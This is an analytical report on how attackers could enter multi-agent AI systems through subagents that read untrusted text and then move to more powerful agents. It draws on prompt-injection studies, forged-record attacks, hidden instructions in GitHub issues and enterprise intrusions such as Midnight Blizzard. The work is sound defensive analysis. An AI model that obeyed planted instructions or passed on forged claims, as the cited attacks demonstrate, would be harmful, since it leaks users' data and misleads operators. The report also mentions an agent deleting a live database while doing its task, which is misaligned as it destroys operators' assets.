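# Lateral Movement Through Multi-Agent AI Systems: Are Lightly Supervised Subagents the Likeliest Entry Points?

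## How orchestrated agent systems work and how outsiders influence them

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several language models work on one job. In a common layout, one model, the orchestrator, receives a person's request, assigns parts of it to other models, called subagents, and combines their results into an answer. Subagents often have their own tools for opening web pages, querying databases, running code and sending mail, and some of what they read comes from outsiders. Whether an attacker would most likely get in through a subagent that nobody watches closely, and could then reach agents with more power, depends on how these systems pass text around.

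### Agents, briefs and reports

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Anthropic's 2025 engineering account, *How we built our multi-agent research system*, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is anything the surrounding software will run at the model's request, such as a search or an outgoing email. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the agent's context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next step. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) describes how the software assembles this context afresh at each step from the agent's standing instructions, relevant files and earlier history. A web page the agent has fetched therefore sits in the same text as the developer's instructions.

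An orchestrator is the agent that receives the user's task and can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of it. It sends each subagent a brief, a written description of its part of the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the brief is the only content the orchestrator itself passes to a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent has its own standing instructions but normally starts without the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. The exception is a "fork", which copies the conversation so far. A subagent may open dozens of files, but only its final message, the report, returns to the orchestrator, which may summarise it again before the user reads anything.

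Anthropic found that the orchestrator's brief to each subagent needed to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. When the orchestrator wrote a one-line brief about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026), a study of data theft from orchestrated agent systems, describes the orchestrator as the only agent with a complete view, since the subagents in its design have no information about one another. This view is complete only in that it covers which agents exist and what the orchestrator asked them to do. It does not include the contents of the pages they opened, unless the orchestrator opens those pages too.

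### Why developers divide the work

One reason to use subagents is to keep clutter out of the main agent's conversation. *Subagents*, part of OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, warns that logs and search output bury the useful information in a long conversation, and recommends subagents that return summaries. Another reason is that a developer can specialise a subagent by giving it instructions and tools for one job. For instance, a subagent that reviews documentation can be allowed to read files but not edit them.

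Orchestration can also make research faster. Anthropic's research system cut the time for complex queries by up to 90 percent by starting three to five subagents at once and letting each call several tools in parallel. On an internal test, a Claude Opus 4 orchestrator with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2 percent. Anthropic attributes most of this gain to using more tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill. Its multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance on a public web-browsing test.

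Developers can reduce that bill by running subagents on cheaper models. Anthropic lists cost control among the reasons to use subagents in Claude Code and gives its small Haiku model as the example, although a subagent that a developer defines runs on the parent's model unless someone chooses another. OpenAI's Codex documentation from the spring of 2026 suggested the smaller GPT-5.4-mini for read-heavy scans, large files and supporting documents. These jobs can expose an agent to text written by outsiders, so a developer who follows the advice may well have the weaker model reading that text.

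Subagents also differ in how long they last. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) distinguishes a one-off subagent, which handles one bounded task and ends once it has returned a result, from a persistent "teammate", which stays alive across many assignments and accumulates knowledge of its area. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps its context can carry planted text from one exchange into the next. A one-off agent doesn't keep its context, but it starts from the same predefined instructions every time, so an attacker who corrupts those instructions corrupts every copy. Some products give one-off subagents a degree of persistence. Claude Code offers an optional memory folder that outlives the subagent, and it loads the opening part of the main memory file into the instructions of the next subagent of that type.

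### Prompt injection

Untrusted content is text or data that an outsider can write and an agent may read. Examples include emails, documents and code repositories (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Prompt injection means placing instructions in what a model reads so that the model follows them instead of its operator's.

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, and *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces how its meaning widened. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something into a chatbot to get round its rules. In indirect prompt injection, which researchers described in 2023, the user is the victim. The attacker does not interact with the system directly, but puts instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for somebody's agent to read them. One such page can reach every user whose agent retrieves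 it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simple hypothetical case in which a recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter supplies the CV as data, but the model treats the hidden text as an instruction.

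Indirect injection is the kind that matters for subagents, and it seems harder to stop than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when the attack came through the chat and higher rates when it came through tools and outside content.

### Why models confuse instructions with data

Developers largely solved a similar problem in older software. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database run them. Parameterised queries prevent this by setting the structure of the command before any user's text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this solution does not carry over to language models. Natural language lacks the grammar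 that lets a parser tell code from data in SQL, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C says more bluntly that inside a model there is only ever the "next token".

Developers label the parts of a context with special markers that show which text came from the user, which from a tool and which from the model's own reasoning, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity preserves these distinctions. They wrapped identical passages in different labels, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recover the label from that activity, so the probe could learn only the label's effect. They then took a short conversation about gardening and relabelled all of it as user text. The probe still classified the passages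 written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, at 85 percent on average, despite their user labels.

The same confusion predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues planted text that imitated a model's reasoning, then rewrote it to keep the argument but drop the style. The success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. The second result is stronger evidence because they deliberately changed the style and observed the effect. The attack tests used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may distinguish the roles better.

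Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot, for models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representation. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one internal representation and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate it can reach is

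½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 even the ideal observer errs 5 percent of the time. Only with no overlap at all does the error vanish. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training cannot certify good behaviour over the endless ways of encoding one message.

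The overlap is certain for single words, since "the" has the same representation in an order and in a web page. But Pant and colleagues only assume it for the later states that steer the model's decisions, which is a weakness in their proof. The findings on role confusion make the assumption plausible, at least for the models that Ye and colleagues probed. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but not a very low failure rate, and it does not cover designs in which software outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

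Failure rates have dropped a long way. A chart in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that an attacker has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and a 2.0 percent chance within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model of the same summer, the chance within 15 attempts was 20.0 percent. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent recorded no successful attack in 129 scenarios. Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that some of these attacks may never be fully solved. This is compatible with the low failure rates, because a model that very rarely fails can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

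### Taken over or misled

Those rates measure how often agents obey planted instructions, but an attacker can also use an agent by lying to it. A compromised agent, meaning one that serves an attacker, can therefore be either taken over or misled. An agent that has been taken over carries out the attacker's instructions, while a misled agent keeps to its proper task but passes on the attacker's false claims.

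Naik and colleagues demonstrated a takeover of a system that had a database agent and an agent that sent notifications by email. The attacker could write to a public table but had no access to the private one. When a user with full access asked an ordinary question, the database agent read the attacker's planted text and fetched private data that the user had not asked for. It then had the orchestrator pass the data to the email agent to send to the attacker.

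*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) mostly studies the second condition. Wang and Mannby asked Claude Code and Codex questions about invented events. The true record was in a store of files, and forged records were planted beside it. The forgeries looked like corrections or an archivist's notes and gave no orders. In Claude Code, one set of forgeries changed a right answer to the attacker's answer in 75 of 180 runs in which the orchestrator delegated the reading to a cheaper subagent. An explicit instruction addressed to automated readers failed everywhere Wang and Mannby tried it.

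So a model's good score against prompt injection is weak evidence that it won't repeat a forged fact. The logs would also differ, since the database agent's would contain a query unrelated to the user's question, while the misled subagent's would contain only the searching, reading and reporting it was assigned.

### The support desk

Imagine a company that runs its customer support with an orchestrator and four subagents.

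| Subagent | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Customers' tickets, help pages | Search the help pages, write to a shared notes file |
| Records agent | Customer records, the notes file | Change customer records |
| Mail agent | Customers' replies | Send mail outside the company |
| Reviewer | Text that the orchestrator gives it | Return a verdict (it has no tools) |

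A support manager asks the orchestrator to settle the day's billing complaints. The orchestrator briefs the ticket reader, which reads the tickets, looks up the refund policy, writes its findings in the notes file and reports back. The records agent reads the notes and adjusts the accounts. The mail agent writes to the customers and reads their replies. The reviewer checks a draft of the result, and the manager receives a short message saying the complaints are settled.

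Strangers write the tickets and the replies. Some of their text may also reach the customer records. Naik and colleagues mention a complaint that a company's own software files in a database, where an agent later reads it. Text also passes from the ticket reader to the records agent through the notes file, bypassing the orchestrator, and it stays in that file after a one-off subagent has ended.

Suppose an attacker misleads the ticket reader with a ticket falsely claiming that a manager has already approved a refund. The ticket reader notes the approval as a fact, and the records agent credits the account. Or suppose the attacker takes over the ticket reader by putting instructions in the ticket, and it writes whatever the attacker wants the records agent to read. In both cases the ticket reader is the entry point, the first agent that the attacker compromises, and the records agent does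 the damage.

The manager sees the request and the final message, but not the briefs, reports, notes file and tool calls in between. The reviewer cannot read a ticket to check a claim against it. Some products let users see more. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets them open each subagent's thread, although by default they receive one consolidated response. Products also differ in what they log and when they ask for approval.

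An agent's report can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent then admitted that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. These cases exclude any false or unsupported claims that users didn't challenge.

The claim is that attackers will most likely enter through a lightly overseen subagent. Oversight here means any approval, automatic check, log or later review that could reveal or stop a wrong action. For the claim to hold, such subagents would have to receive more hostile text than the orchestrator does, or follow it more often. The ticket reader fits this description well. The mail agent may suit an attacker better, since it reads strangers' replies and can send mail by itself. The reviewer fits only partly, because its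 work may go entirely unchecked but strangers cannot write to it directly.

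## What lateral movement means and what enterprise intrusions show

Security teams were tracking lateral movement through company networks long before anyone connected AI agents to them. The usual reference for the term is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. MITRE defines lateral movement as "techniques that adversaries use to enter and control remote systems on a network". Intruders often won't find what they want on the first laptop they get into, so they explore the network and work through several machines and accounts until they reach it. Some intruders install remote-control software. Others use stolen passwords and the network's own administrative tools, which can be harder to notice.

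ATT&CK treats initial access, privilege escalation and persistence as separate categories from lateral movement. Initial access is getting in, privilege escalation is gaining stronger permissions, and persistence is keeping access after a restart or a changed password. Suppose an intruder guesses a trainee's password and logs in to the trainee's laptop (initial access). They exploit a flaw in the laptop's software to become its administrator (privilege escalation), then create a hidden account (persistence). Lateral movement begins only when they use something on the laptop, such as a saved password, to log in to a file server. One action can belong to two categories. If the saved password is the server administrator's, the login is both lateral movement and privilege escalation.

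MITRE's wording is a little too narrow for agents, because the attacker behind the support desk's false refund approval never takes control of any agent. Lateral movement can be defined more widely as extending a compromise from the entry point to other machines, accounts or agents, including agents that the attacker has only misled. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a hard case for any such definition, because the intruders were themselves AI agents, while this report is about intruders who move through agents.

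### The identity graph

In most large organisations, people log in once and can then use many machines and services. Their computer keeps a credential (a password, key or token that proves who they are) and presents it whenever they connect to another one. Anyone who controls the computer can use the credential too.

This makes it possible to draw the network as a graph. The nodes are machines and accounts, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can use a credential or permission to control the second. Take the trainee again. A technician once logged in to the trainee's laptop to repair it, and the technician's account has administrative rights on every laptop in the building, including the chief administrator's. The graph then contains this path:

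trainee's account → trainee's laptop → technician's account → administrator's laptop → administrator's account

The trainee has no special permissions, and each arrow has a sensible reason. The second arrow is probably the dangerous one, and it exists only because a powerful account logged in to an unimportant machine.

In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) gave an early description of the problem, which they called an identity snowball attack. An intruder uses the accounts logged in to one machine to take over more machines, then repeats the process with the accounts logged in there. The attack needs no flaw in the login system. In Kerberos, their example, a user's machine receives a ticket that lets it make requests in the user's name, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the ticket.

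They then measured how far a snowball attack could spread in a real, unnamed organisation. Their graph covered eight and a half days in March 2007. It had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups (lists of accounts that share permissions), with about 4.5 million arrows between them. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines.

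To test whether this result depended on tickets persisting too long, Dunagan and colleagues repeated the calculation for 100 machines, assuming that every ticket disappeared immediately after login and that no login they had seen would recur. From the median starting point, an intruder could still take over more than 700 machines within a day.

These are calculations about what an intruder could do. Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large enterprise at the time, and they studied only one organisation in detail because the data could guide an attack on it. Still, the result means that an intruder's choice of first machine hardly mattered in that network.

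Heat-ray, the software they tested as a remedy, looks for the arrows whose removal would cut the most paths, proposes removing them to an administrator, and learns from the answers which changes people will accept. In the first round, 78 accepted changes reduced the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453, and after ten rounds 41 were left. Simpler rules did much worse. Stripping administrative rights from the groups that combined many members with many machines left more than 503 dangerous starting points, and restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 776. Applying both rules together left more than 240. Those rules select accounts and groups by their own connections, whereas Heat-ray also follows where the paths through them lead.

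An identity graph of the support desk would show no arrow from the ticket reader to the customer records, because the ticket reader holds no credential for them. Yet its notes steer the records agent, which does have access. A graph of an agent system therefore needs arrows for text that one agent writes and another trusts, as well as for credentials.

### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service. In January 2024 Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the group had been reading its corporate email. The fuller technical account that Microsoft (2024) published later that month gives the order of events:

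1. From late November 2023 the group tried a few likely passwords against a limited number of accounts, a method called password spraying. It kept the number of attempts low and routed them through home internet connections to avoid detection.
2. One password worked. It belonged to an old account in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that ran no live services. The account did not have multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password.
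3. From there the group found and took over an old test application. This application had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
4. The group created more applications of its own, and a new user account to approve them.
5. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that allows access to mailboxes.
6. Through those applications it read and copied email from a "very small percentage" of corporate accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in the security and legal teams.

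The group gained initial access by guessing a password. Its most important lateral movement was taking over the application, which let it move from a test area into the company's corporate environment. The extra applications gave it persistence. Microsoft points out that intruders who control such applications can keep their access even after losing the account they started with.

Two lapses made this possible. The group got in because the test account lacked multifactor authentication, and it reached executives' mail because a test application had excessive permissions. Without those permissions, the group would have had to find another way out of the test area. Microsoft says that if the same team set up that tenant today, company policy would require multifactor authentication, but it doesn't explain why a test application had such access.

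Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, and investigators traced it through logs of activity in the mail system. In January Microsoft had found no evidence of access to source code. Dissent's *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024) reproduces Microsoft's statement from March, which said that the group was using information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. People had put passwords and keys in emails, so the mailboxes contained paths to other systems that nobody would have found by listing permissions.

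### The Salesloft Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot acquired by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Companies put the chatbot on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where many of them keep customer records and support cases. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one application use another on a customer's behalf without logging in each time. Drift held a token for each connected customer.

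Salesloft traced the theft to its GitHub account, where it stored source code, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. Between March and June 2025, the intruder used the account to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows, and also explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens there, without needing to deceive the chatbot at any point.

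Google's threat analysts report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The intruder searched this data for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, and used other tokens, from Drift's email connection, to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

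Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a day-by-day account. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August, listed what was there, and returned over the next few days to study how the support system worked. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare learned of the breach from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the intruder was last active.

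Cloudflare had used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact it. Through Drift, the intruder obtained what customers had written to support, including keys that some had pasted in while asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, which let a program act on a customer's account, and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens, and the intruder reached none of Cloudflare's other systems.

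The outcome depended on what each token gave access to. A customer with live cloud keys in its support cases was much worse off than one whose cases held only names and phone numbers. The Record reports that someone also tried a stolen Drift token against Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, and failed. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), by SpecterOps, a security company whose business is mapping such access paths, argues that customers saw Drift as just another approved app, when in practice they had extended their trust into Salesloft's cloud.

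Neglect is harder to establish at Salesloft than at Microsoft. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account, so the account may have been badly protected, or the intruder may have gotten past good security. Neglect is clearer among the customers, few of whom seem to have asked what data the chat tool could read.

### How intruders get in and how long they stay

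Two annual reports give a better idea of what is typical than two cases can, although they count different things. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, carried out in 2025. Mandiant's clients called in specialists, so minor breaches are probably rare among them. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Those breaches took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

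| First way in | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 13% |
| Phishing (tricking a person) | 11% by voice, 6% by email | 16% |
| Another intruder's earlier break-in | 10% | no separate figure in the summary |

Mandiant's percentages exclude investigations that did not identify how the attacker got in, and Verizon's exclude breaches due to error or misuse by insiders. The two sources give very similar figures for software flaws. In Verizon's data, software flaws have overtaken stolen credentials for the first time, although Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change in Verizon's categories.

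Mandiant attributes 5 percent of intrusions to the compromise of another organisation, while Verizon finds third-party involvement in 48 percent of breaches. The figures differ because Mandiant counts only the first way in, and Verizon's category is much broader. Even the first way in depends on whose systems are being considered. In the Drift theft, using the tokens was a late step in a long intrusion for Salesloft but initial access for Cloudflare. Anyone who counts entry points therefore has to decide first where one system ends and the next begins, and a company that rents some of its agents from outside suppliers will have to make the same decision.

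The overall figures may also be a poor guide to agent systems, which depend more on connected accounts and cloud services than on old server software. In Mandiant's breakdown of cloud intrusions, reported by SecurityWeek, voice phishing accounted for 23 percent, third parties for 17 percent and software flaws for only 6 percent. Intruders got in by using someone's trust or access more often than by exploiting software flaws, and this is closer to how an attacker would approach a ticket reader.

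Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside before anyone notices. The median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. *M-Trends 2026* puts the median for espionage at 122 days (Kutscher, 2026). Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases. In the rest, somebody else told them, as happened with Cloudflare.

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to another group that does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Thirty percent of ransomware cases began with another group's earlier compromise. A security team that leaves a minor alert for a few hours may therefore respond too late.

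### Is the first asset usually a minor one?

Both detailed cases began somewhere that few people would have considered important to the company, and Heat-ray explains how an attacker can spread from such a starting point. But neither annual report records how important the first machine or account was, so we can't tell from them how common such starting points are.

Some of Mandiant's evidence, however, shows attackers entering through valuable systems. The three flaws that its investigators saw exploited most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. These are central platforms that hold a company's finances, operations or internal documents, so an intruder who breaks into one may already have what they came for. Mandiant adds that attackers often use these platforms to reach other systems, so an intrusion that starts in a valuable system can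 still involve lateral movement.

Routers and the devices that connect remote staff to the network look like basic infrastructure, and many run no monitoring software, but passwords pass through them. Kutscher describes espionage groups that collected credentials and sensitive data from such devices without going deeper into the network. Similarly, the support desk's mail agent can send mail by itself, so an attacker who compromised it might not need to go further.

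Enterprise experience supports a modest version of the claim about entry, that intruders often get in through something minor but also use the main entry points. There is stronger evidence that the harm depends on where an intruder can go next. Midnight Blizzard's test account mattered because of one application's permissions, and the same Drift theft had very different results for Okta and for the companies whose data was taken. To estimate the harm from a compromised subagent, it would be more useful to examine the paths leading out of it than its position in the hierarchy.

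### What neglect changes

Intruders seem to stay longer on unmonitored devices, where they are harder to notice. Kutscher describes malware on unmonitored network devices that went undetected for nearly 400 days, compared with a median of 14 days for intrusions overall. Many companies delete logs after 90 days, so by the time they found the malware, they could no longer see how it had arrived. The lack of monitoring may not explain the whole difference, because the groups that choose these devices are also unusually patient and skilled, and the median for espionage in general is 122 days.

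Does neglect also make entry likelier, or do investigators just notice it afterwards? An investigator who looks hard at any breached company will find old accounts and missing updates. To learn whether these mattered, one needs to know how common they are among accounts and machines that nobody broke into. Let *e* be the share of entry points that their owners had neglected and *n* the share of all comparable assets that are neglected. Neglect then multiplies the risk of entry by

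(*e* / *n*) ÷ ((1 − *e*) / (1 − *n*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of entry points were neglected assets. If 70 percent of all assets are neglected too, the odds ratio is 1 and neglect makes no difference. If only 10 percent of all assets are neglected, the odds ratio is 21. The 70 percent figure from breached companies is compatible with either case.

The headline figures from Mandiant and Verizon cover intrusions, with no matching group of assets that escaped, so they can't settle the question. Verizon does give a hint about *n*. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. Unfixed flaws are so common that finding one at a breached company is weak evidence that the flaw made a breach more likely.

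Good maintenance also has limits. Kutscher puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers were using a flaw a week before its maker released a fix. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before its fix came out in April 2025, and Mandiant's analysts tracked six more that exploited it afterwards. Prompt updating could have kept out only the later six.

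Mandiant's percentages could also be biased in the opposite direction, by undercounting neglected entry points. They exclude cases where investigators never learned how the intruder got in, which can happen when logs have expired.

The best evidence that neglect helps an intruder get in comes from the details of individual cases. At Microsoft, the guessed password would not have been enough if the account had required a second login check. Midnight Blizzard also kept its attempts few and scattered, because many failures in a row would have locked the accounts or raised an alarm. Monitoring can therefore reduce the chance of entry by limiting how many times an attacker can try, even though it blocks nothing directly.

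This last effect probably carries over to agents. Repeated attempts raise an attacker's odds even against a resistant model, so a company that notices the first few hostile tickets and blocks their sender removes much of the risk. If nobody looks at what the ticket reader receives, the attacker can keep sending tickets. The comparison with neglected accounts is otherwise weaker than it looks, because a missing login check lets a stolen password work, whereas a missing log does not make a model more likely to obey any given ticket. Enterprise intrusions also provide no evidence on whether subagents read more hostile text than other agents or are easier to fool.

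## What makes an agent a likely entry point

The idea that attackers will most likely get in through a lightly supervised subagent rests on five premises:

1. Subagents read untrusted content.
2. They are easy to compromise.
3. They hold tools.
4. Nobody watches them closely.
5. Other agents act on their reports.

An agent can fit all five premises, and the support desk's ticket reader nearly does. Only two of them, what the agent reads and how easily hostile text compromises it, determine how often an attacker gets in. The other three, its tools, the lack of oversight and the other agents' trust in its reports, determine how much damage follows.

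Suppose two copies of the ticket reader run on the same model and read the same tickets. The first can only write reports. The second can also issue refunds, leaves no log, and reports to a records agent that accepts whatever it receives. An attack through a hostile ticket is equally likely to begin at either copy, but the second is much more dangerous once compromised.

Tools and oversight can still affect entry indirectly, by changing how much hostile text an agent reads. A browsing tool brings in pages that strangers wrote, and monitoring can cut off a persistent sender. Attackers also choose their targets, and one who knows what the mail agent can do may ignore the ticket reader. Counts of hostile messages from before attackers understood the system may therefore poorly predict later attacks.

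### Counting entries and harm

Exposure is how often an agent reads content that an attacker could have written. Susceptibility is the probability that an attacker's content compromises the agent that reads it. Most of what strangers write is harmless, so a count of entries needs only the hostile part of the exposure, meaning the share of tasks in which the agent reads something an attacker did write:

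entries at an agent = tasks × exposure × susceptibility

The harm that follows from those entries is:

expected harm = entries × (own harm + probability of onward movement × harm there)

"Own harm" is the damage an attacker can do with the agent's own tools. "Harm there" is the damage the attacker can do at the next agent, if they reach it.

This example uses invented numbers. The support desk handles 10,000 tasks, every agent has a susceptibility of 10 percent, and harm is measured in arbitrary units.

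| Agent | Tasks with hostile text | Entries | Harm per compromise | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Mail agent | 20 | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Records agent | 10 | 1 | 50 | 50 |

Attackers get in most often through the ticket reader, which accounts for 10 of the 13 entries but only 10 of the 120 units of direct harm. The mail agent's tools do the most damage.

If an attacker who has compromised the ticket reader can steer the records agent 30 percent of the time, the ticket reader's expected harm becomes 10 × (1 + 0.3 × 50) = 160. That makes it the most dangerous of the three agents, even though its own tools can do almost nothing. A check between the two agents that stops 80 percent of these onward attacks lowers the probability to 6 percent and the expected harm to 10 × (1 + 0.06 × 50) = 40. The ticket reader is still the most likely entry point, with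 10 entries, but its expected harm is now the lowest of the three.

The ranking by harm could easily change. The ticket reader ranks above the mail agent if it can steer the records agent more than 10 percent of the time, and few companies will know that probability to within 10 percentage points. The ranking by entries is less likely to change, because the mail agent would have to be more than five times as susceptible as the ticket reader to rank above it. But susceptibility varies between agents, and Wang and Mannby found that the weakest agent determined the error rate of the whole system.

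In a February 2026 article for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that attackers will get in and to focus on stopping what they do next. The example partly supports this advice, because the check removed three quarters of the harm without preventing any entries. But preventing entries also helps, and the two effects multiply. Halving the number of hostile tickets that reach the ticket reader would cut its harm from 160 to 80 without the check, and from 40 to 20 with it.

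### How much hostile text agents read

Few people have measured how often hostile text reaches agents in ordinary use. One measurement comes from GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue, usually to report a bug, and many projects now have agents that sort the issues. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million issues, comments and proposed code changes for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items.

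At that rate, a support desk would receive about one attack in every 3.3 million tickets. The example uses a much higher, invented rate of 100 attacks per 10,000 tickets, so it is useful only for comparing agents with one another.

A project that attackers have singled out will see far more attacks than average. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted agents that a project's own maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run automated tests. In one in five, the attacker named the agent's real tools or output fields, and so had evidently read the project's configuration first. In July 2026, for instance, somebody filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained a hidden comment addressed to the agent that looks for duplicate reports, intended to make it expose an access token.

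The count also misses attacks that put the instruction in a visible title, because Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text. But it includes attempts that may not succeed. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. Stripping out the hidden comments stopped all of the attacks.

Confirmed harm from such attacks is rarer still. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 incidents involving AI agents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and analysed the 199 that they had verified and met their other criteria. Of these, 89 were demonstrations that researchers staged against real products, and 76 of those used prompt injection. Another 72 incidents caused real harm, but only two of those involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. In a typical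 case, an agent doing its assigned work deleted a database without detecting that the live site depended on it.

Public reports are incomplete, since a company whose agent passed on a false refund approval might never find out, and has little reason to disclose it if it does. Still, two reported cases are far too few to show where real attackers prefer to enter. Most of the evidence on entry comes from researchers, who choose the entry point themselves.

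Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. In roughly 30 of them, the attacker's text arrived in something like a web page, an email, a calendar invitation or a bug report. In the few others, the attacker typed it in directly. The review supports the idea that attacks begin at agents that read text from strangers, but it can't show that those agents are usually subagents, because most of the targets were single assistants.

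The review also records how far each attack went. By the paper's own table, 11 of the 36 reached lateral movement:

| Period | Cases | Reached lateral movement |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 |

Brodt and colleagues give different counts of the attacks that went through at least four of their seven stages. The abstract gives 21 and the introduction 15, while their table of stages adds up to 22. Fifteen is the table's figure for the last period alone. The text and the table agree on the lateral-movement figures. The rise in lateral movement from a quarter of cases to more than a third might reflect more capable attacks, or only researchers' growing interest in demonstrating them.

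This review also uses "lateral movement" broadly, to include an assistant that opens another application on the same phone and an email assistant that copies hostile text into outgoing mail. Brodt and colleagues label only one of the 11 cases, a laboratory demonstration from October 2024, as movement between agents.

### From an outward-facing agent to a powerful one

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, tested the sequence that the claim about subagents describes. They built systems in which one agent read outside web pages or files, and another could change files and run commands but took input only from other agents. The attacker could plant text in the outside material and had to get the second agent to act on it.

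They first tested two existing attacks, which had succeeded up to 77 percent of the time against single agents. Neither got a multi-agent system to do anything harmful. In the case they examined closely, the planted text reached the browsing agent, but the instruction never reached the agents further along. Dividing the work had protected the system, at least against an attacker who didn't know how it was divided.

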